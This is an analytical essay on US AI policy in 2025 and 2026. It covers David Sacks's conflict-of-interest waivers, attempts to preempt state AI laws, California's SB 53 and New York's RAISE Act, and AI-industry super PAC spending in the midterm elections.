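The relevant statute, section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), bars executive branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. It also covers "special Government employees", the category for temporary staff to which Sacks belonged. Giving advice counts as taking part. The interests of an employee's spouse, minor children and general partners, and of any organisation he serves as an officer or partner, count as his own.

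A "particular matter" can be a contract with one company or a rule for one industry, but not a broad policy for the whole economy. If an official owns shares in an AI startup and recommends that an agency buy its software, he has broken the law even if the software was the best available and he would have recommended it anyway. Prosecutors therefore do not have to resolve the hardest question in the dispute over venture capital, which is whether people take a position because they stand to gain from it.

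An official can avoid the ban by obtaining a waiver. He must fully disclose the interest to the person responsible for his appointment, who must determine in writing, in advance, that it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of his service. For much of the White House staff, the president has delegated this decision to his own counsel, so the people who judge the conflict work for the president who wanted to hire the official.

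### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks received two waivers. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the cryptocurrency waiver, dated 5 March 2025, which covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". It let him work on rules for the whole industry, but not on a decision about a single company in which he had a stake. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that he and Craft had by then sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own.

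The White House posted the AI waiver in June. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was divesting his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he also sold his Amazon holdings, but that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies connected to AI. Kathleen Clark of Washington University in St. Louis, who specialises in government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis.

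Sacks gave up potential profit through the sales, which also removed some obvious conflicts of interest. For instance, he no longer owned shares in xAI when he criticised its competitors. He kept mostly stakes in smaller companies, as is usual for a venture investor. Laws for frontier models would affect most of these companies only indirectly, but many other state AI laws, such as rules for software that screens job applicants, could apply to them directly. He therefore had a stronger remaining interest in blocking state AI laws of every kind than in blocking only the safety laws for the largest developers.

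On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*. It counted 708 technology investments held by Sacks, at least 449 of which had ties to AI. His filings had classified 438 of his investments as software or hardware companies, even though those companies sold or advertised AI. The filings didn't include the value of his remaining stakes or when he sold the others, so the Times could not establish whether he had profited from his government work.

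Because most software startups advertised some use of AI by 2025, the 449 figure shows how widely Sacks had invested, not how much he stood to gain. A single large stake could matter more than 400 tiny ones. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) describes how the AI company Vultron, when it announced a $22 million funding round in July 2025, advertised that one of its investors was the firm "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks". Such a connection can help a company even if the investor never changes a policy.

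Sacks called the investigation a "nothing burger" and said he had "debunked in detail" the accusations reporters put to him over five months (Ha, 2025, *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*). His lawyers complained that the Times had ignored ethics guidance (The Block, 2025, *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims*). Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Times that Sacks had addressed potential conflicts and called his insights "an invaluable asset".

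A column in Fortune (2025) made the best case for Sacks. It argued that he was unpaid, knew the industry far better than most politicians, and, with an estimated $2 billion, seemed unlikely to have gone to Washington for money. Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics considered him conflict free. But an official needs a waiver only because he has a financial interest, and a valid waiver makes his work legal without removing that interest. His wealth doesn't rule out a financial motive either, because if his remaining AI holdings were just 2% of $2 billion, they would be worth $40 million. The column acknowledged that he and his friends would naturally benefit if he did the job well.

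### The Senate votes 99 to 1

The investors' most ambitious request was preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Andreessen supported this moratorium, and so did Sam Altman of OpenAI, a company that had seemed to fit Andreessen's 2023 cartel charge.

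Senators first tried to save the moratorium on state AI laws by tying it to federal money for broadband. Republican governors objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that it would block laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Investors with allies in the White House had supported it, so its near-unanimous defeat is hard to reconcile with the idea that venture money controlled AI policy.

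Three weeks later the administration published its AI Action Plan. It encouraged open models, which a16z had wanted since 2023, and recommended loosening state and federal rules that held back AI. But Meta and many academics also wanted open models, and the administration was hostile to regulation, so it had little need for a venture firm to suggest loosening the rules.

### From startup costs to China and the "patchwork"

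During the SB 1047 fight, investors had mainly argued that the bill would hurt startups. In 2025 they and their allies in government relied more on competition with China. "The consequences of losing the race are unthinkable", Sacks said at the Action Plan event (Fortune, 2025). Andreessen and Horowitz had already written in 2024 that American technological supremacy was a political issue "on par with any other", though they presented startups as the key to it.

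The two defences lead to different policies. If the problem is that small companies can't afford to comply, a legislature can exempt them. If the problem is that any delay helps China, exempting startups doesn't solve it, because the largest laboratories are the ones competing with China. The China argument therefore protects Big Tech as much as Little Tech. It can also easily support an opposing position, and Khosla had already cited competition with China as a reason to keep powerful models closed. Applying the argument to a particular state law requires estimating how much that law would slow a laboratory. Publishing a safety plan might take a few employees some weeks, while a licence that took a year to obtain would be a serious handicap.

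The other new defence was that fifty states would produce a "patchwork" of conflicting rules. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who appeared with Casado in December 2024, counted about 600 AI proposals across 45 states over the previous year. The concern is reasonable, even though most proposals never become law. If complying with each state's rules cost $20,000 a year, a company selling in twenty states would pay $400,000. That is a fifth of revenue for a startup earning $2 million, but 0.02% for a company earning $2 billion.

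The patchwork of state laws is a good argument for one national law but a poor one for the House moratorium, which would have removed the state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Anyone who objected only to the patchwork should have been willing to accept a strict national standard.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing his fear of increasingly capable AI. Sacks replied on X on 14 October. He accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Andreessen had made much the same charge against unnamed companies in 2023, but Sacks was a government official helping to set the policy that Anthropic had to follow.

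Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He said Anthropic preferred a national standard but had opposed the ten-year moratorium. He also said it had backed California's SB 53, which put its main burdens on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

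The revenue threshold is the strongest part of this reply, because a law that exempts startups can't shield Anthropic from them. Anthropic could still benefit from a law that makes OpenAI or Google match precautions it already takes, since that would reduce any disadvantage of taking them. Its warnings about danger may also attract customers who want a careful supplier. Sacks was right to look for a financial interest, but he exaggerated Anthropic's role in the state proposals. The ones Song counted came before SB 53, and Anthropic had asked California to weaken the best known of them, SB 1047.

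### Preemption by executive order

Republicans in Congress revived their effort to block state AI laws in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. After that effort also failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. It also assigned Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

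Later that month a16z published its own proposal for Congress. Under the proposal, the federal government would regulate how companies develop models and set a national transparency standard, while states would keep policing harmful uses. The order gave the firm part of what it wanted, but a president can't repeal state laws. By late 2026 the firm had got much of what Trump could grant on his own, but it was still waiting for Congress to pass a statute.

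Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes where the effort to block state AI laws stood on 29 November 2026. The White House had published a framework in March calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission had no such authority. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled.

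Sacks left his post on 26 March 2026, six days after the White House published its framework. He told Bloomberg that his time as a special government employee had ended, Reuters reported. The law limits such employees to 130 days of work a year, and Senator Warren's office (2025) had questioned in September whether he was exceeding the limit. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, and The Daily Signal reported that Andreessen would also join it.

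Section 208 has a separate waiver for special government employees on advisory committees like this one. The appointing official may certify that the need for someone's services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest", even if the person's financial interest is substantial. An adviser with large AI holdings can therefore qualify for a waiver more easily than Sacks could in his old job.

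Sacks also seems to have kept his influence. In May 2026 Trump rejected a draft order on AI security hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June imposed no new mandatory rules. That September, Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Days later Trump announced plans to appoint a new AI czar (Gold, *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, 2026).

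The leading proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But on 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would set a national minimum but let states keep or add more protective laws, so rules could still vary by state.

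## SB 53, the RAISE Act and election spending (2025 to 2026)

While Republicans in Washington were trying to block state AI laws, California enacted SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 placed almost no requirements on startups. If investors had opposed SB 1047 mainly because of its cost to small companies, they had much less reason to oppose SB 53.

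### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 mostly replaces liability with disclosure. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

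Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. With each new model, developers must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

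A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. But the civil penalty clause mentions only large developers. A startup that builds its product on someone else's model, without training past the threshold, has no duties under the law.

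The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what Wiener gave up, including the shutdown requirement, the duties that applied before training, and the annual outside audits. He also gave up the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that spent $200 million on computing could have faced a $20 million penalty for a first violation of SB 1047, twenty times the maximum under SB 53. Each company also writes its own safety plan under SB 53, so it can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

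### What remained of the startup argument

Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, granted that SB 53 "includes some thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups". But he said it still risked squeezing startups out by regulating how companies develop AI, according to Tech Policy Press. In a statement to Reuters, quoted by Industry Insider — California, he said the biggest danger was the precedent of states taking the lead, which would leave startups facing "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes".

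This is mainly an objection to laws that other states might pass later. It has some basis, because SB 53's findings state that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. But SB 53 also overrides new local rules on the same subject, and it lets developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule if the state approves one. McCune's concession is better evidence about the law than his warning, because it weakened his own side's case.

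The large companies' positions did not fit the cartel theory either. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Meta called it a positive step, but TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Supporting the law meant little change for Anthropic and Meta, since the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily.

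Fei-Fei Li had opposed SB 1047 while a16z was an investor in her company. She and two of her co-authors on the report Newsom had commissioned praised SB 53 in a statement included in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). They wrote that the law moved California towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Because a16z still opposed the law, her change of position is better explained by what the two bills contained than by the firm's investment.

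### The argument from interstate commerce

a16z was also making a constitutional argument, one that could apply to a state law even if it exempted startups. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy set it out on a16z's website on 2 September 2025 (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*). The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that trade even when Congress has passed no law, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

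A state law can break this rule by discriminating against out-of-state businesses, by imposing a burden on interstate trade that is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, or by controlling business conducted entirely in other states. According to a Vanderbilt Law School analysis, none of the significant state AI laws treats out-of-state businesses differently, so a challenger would have to rely on one of the other two grounds.

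The main obstacle is a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. Farmers could change their whole operation, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI startups lack these options. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop people in New York from using them, and it can't write a safety plan that covers only New York. If its product is free, it can't raise the price to cover compliance costs.

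The point about published weights is a good one. But they also claimed that New York's RAISE Act would force Little Tech to divert money and staff to compliance, although the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. They mentioned the bill's cost threshold but didn't give the figure. Their examples of companies with free products were Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, none of which is a typical startup.

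Seven months later, Ramaswamy and Perault wrote in *The Evidence Gap* (2026) that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. That may be true, but it is also a problem for their first essay, which said the costs of state AI laws may "substantially outweigh" the benefits without estimating what the RAISE Act would cost a developer. Even the American Innovators Network (2025), an ally that also campaigns for Little Tech, accepted that a law's practical effects in other states are not enough by themselves to make it invalid.

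### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. She signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, on condition that legislators pass the amendments they had agreed with her.

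| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Bans release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
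| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new threshold matters most for companies with large investments and small sales. A startup that had raised $1 billion, spent $200 million on computing and earned $20 million would have been covered by the June version but exempt from the main duties in the December version. Venture firms fund this kind of company. The change also exempts a developer whose model could be as dangerous as one from Google.

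a16z's essay had warned that the June version could stop a developer from releasing an open model at all, and the December deal removed that provision. It also gave New York and California the same thresholds, which made the predicted patchwork less of a problem in those two states. New York still kept its faster deadline and added a dedicated enforcement office, so the two laws aren't identical.

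### Leading the Future

By then the investors had a new way to influence such laws. In August 2025 a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) also lists Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity among the network's donors. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each.

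Horowitz had promised in 2023 to give startups a voice separate from Big Tech's, but a16z was now funding a campaign alongside OpenAI's president. The alliance makes financial sense because a16z owned shares in OpenAI, but it is hard to describe as Little Tech against Big Tech.

Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that a16z had helped to fund. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, had advised Fairshake. Fairshake raised a very large sum and spent it opposing candidates who wanted strict rules and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 it helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and Congress later passed a law on stablecoins that the industry wanted. Such a group can also influence politicians it never attacks, if they expect it to target them next.

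Leading the Future said it wanted a "clear, consistent national framework" that would help the United States beat China, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Its advertisements didn't always make that case to voters. In Texas, one of its super PACs spent about $372,000 on a commercial calling Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the commercial didn't explicitly mention AI, though it included a line about technology investment to "defeat China".

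### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, while the RAISE Act awaited Hochul's decision, the network chose Bores as its first target. He was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Its first advertisement against him, unlike the one in Texas, was about his support for AI regulation.

CNBC reports that Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger RAISE Act than the one Hochul signed. Leading the Future supported the final law, and Vlasto cited this to show that the group wasn't against all state regulation. It is consistent to accept a law with $1 million penalties and oppose one with $10 million penalties and a ban on risky releases. But protecting ordinary startups doesn't explain the campaign against Bores, because even the stronger June version didn't cover them. In Congress, Bores would also have had a say in the national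 law that Leading the Future wanted, and he was promising more rules for AI development, chatbots and data centres.

Bores made the attack part of his campaign. He told NOTUS that the donors' $100 million was in some sense just a venture capital investment, because their returns could be trillions. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigned for SB 53, claimed that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be partly right, but Bores also had a lot of money behind him.

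Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two AI networks spent $21.3 million on the race, including money spent for and against Bores. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million opposing him. Stan estimates that Public First, the rival network, spent about $15 million supporting him, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from all the super PACs favouring AI safety. The estimates don't add up exactly, but on any of them Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future.

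Bores lost in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been expected to win and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, so the result is weak evidence of the effect of AI money. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the seat was still going to a supporter of the law.

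### Anthropic and Public First

The accusation of buying influence also applies to supporters of AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to the Public First super PACs. Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, according to WYSU (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network.

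Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its donation on elections, but the donation could still support election spending indirectly. If a group plans to spend $20 million on public education and $20 million on elections, a donor who pays for the education frees the group's other money for elections. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, though Anthropic disclosed its own gift.

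Anthropic, like a16z, had a financial interest in the rules it campaigned for. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic hadn't promoted such laws. His group had opposed SB 53, so he isn't neutral. The two networks were closer on policy than their advertising suggested. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC he could accept federal preemption if Congress passed comprehensive rules.

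### The November results

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries. But AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who usually win, so a high success rate doesn't show that the money affected the results.

The general election was harder for the AI super PACs. Stan reports that they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. The most Leading the Future spent on a candidate in a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by Leading the Future or Public First lost. Since Public First's Republicans did badly too, the swing to the Democrats probably mattered more than anyone's position on AI.

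Fairshake's results were worse for the theory behind Leading the Future, which is that politicians obey such groups because they fear them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio despite $64 million of crypto spending against him.

Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). When a committee pays a new company that then pays others, the public may not learn who finally received the money. A watchdog alleged that the arrangement broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

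### What a $25 million donation shows about motive

Andreessen's 2023 writings didn't show how much he cared about AI policy, because essays cost almost nothing to write. A $25 million donation does show that, but it doesn't reveal his motives.

Suppose an investor expects $2 billion in carried interest from AI companies. A donation of $25 million pays for itself if it raises that sum by 1.25%. But someone who sincerely believes that slowing AI down will cost lives, as Andreessen wrote in his manifesto, would also have a strong reason to give. The test used earlier for testimony applies here:

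P(donation | financial motive) / P(donation | sincere belief).

If both motives make the donation about equally likely, it barely helps to tell them apart. It slightly favours belief, because lighter rules would benefit every AI investor, including those who gave nothing, so a purely selfish investor might prefer to let others pay. This reasoning is weaker for someone with very large holdings.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that people with a financial stake in AI are buying favourable policies. That stake helps explain who gave, but not which side they took. Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth close to $1 trillion, yet Anthropic funded one network and OpenAI's president funded an opposing one. Donating in support of a law that would clearly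 cost the donor money would be better evidence of conviction. Anthropic came closest, since the laws it supported applied to it, but they mostly required things it was already doing.
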